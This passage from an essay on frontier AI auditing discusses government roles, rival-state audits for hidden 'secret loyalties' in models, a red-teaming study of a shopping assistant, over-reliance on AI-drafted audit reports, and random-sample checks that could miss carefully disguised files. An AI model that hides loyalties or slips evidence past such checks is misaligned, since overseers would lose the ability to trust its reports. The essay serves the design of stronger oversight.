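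Leaving governments out would create other problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects that AAL-4 audits will need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. To make it harder for any one government to capture the process, the paper suggests an oversight body with several sources of funding and a board whose members several governments could appoint and remove. Baker and colleagues point out that countries may trust a third party more readily than a rival, but that a third party would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

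A rival government might be a useful auditor because it has a strong incentive to look for a secret loyalty. If it found none, that would be more convincing than an all-clear from the government that stood to benefit. It might also make false accusations, but those would be easier to check than an all-clear, because an auditor that finds a loyalty can share the conversations that reveal it, and a neutral laboratory can try them on the same model.

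A sealed auditor that answers only yes or no would lose this advantage. A treaty could therefore provide that a "yes" releases the incriminating conversations to a laboratory both sides chose in advance.

No government is likely to let a rival examine the models its armed forces use. In a democracy, the legislature could instead appoint auditors with security clearances, including some chosen by the opposition. They would need their own AI auditor, or at least to run their own tests on one the government supplied, because the government could have tampered with it. Such audits would be much harder to arrange in a country without an independent legislature or courts.

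### Dividing the work between AI and people

The practical case for AI auditors is strong. An AI developer produces far more logs and transcripts than people can read, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. AI agents could check new records continuously. They could also summarise sensitive material for human auditors without revealing confidential details, but a misled agent could also leave out evidence of a breach.

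AI agents can also make human auditors more effective. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 71 people tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, both with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With their help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. However, the suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next.

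The participants were supposed to make the final judgement themselves, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. A human signature on an audit may therefore add less scrutiny than it appears to. To counter this, auditors could write down their own judgement of a case before they see the AI's.

Professional auditors don't seem to have solved this problem either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that the country's six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

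There are still good reasons to make a person responsible for the verdict. A regulator can fine a human auditor or revoke their accreditation, which gives the auditor a reason to recheck doubtful findings. These penalties don't give a model the same incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

A signature can have this effect only if the person has time to check some of the work. Suppose an AI auditor clears a million files, and a human team rereads 500 of them at random. If 1% of the cleared files contained evidence of a breach, the team would have a 99% chance of drawing at least one. If only one file in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 5%. Random checks can show that an auditor is generally unreliable, but they would probably miss a few carefully disguised files. The team should also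 choose some files deliberately, such as those from the company's most important training runs.

People are most needed for questions of judgement. AI agents can gather the evidence, but a person has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the public can reasonably expect that person to explain the decision.

Confidentiality makes this division of work harder. An official can't check a bare yes or no from a sealed auditor, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the answer in the usual way. They could still be responsible for choosing the auditor, testing it on planted breaches and deciding when to demand a closer look. Under a treaty, the isolated human assessors that Harack and colleagues describe could take that closer look. Few people would accept such isolation for routine inspections, but some might if a dispute threatened to end the agreement.
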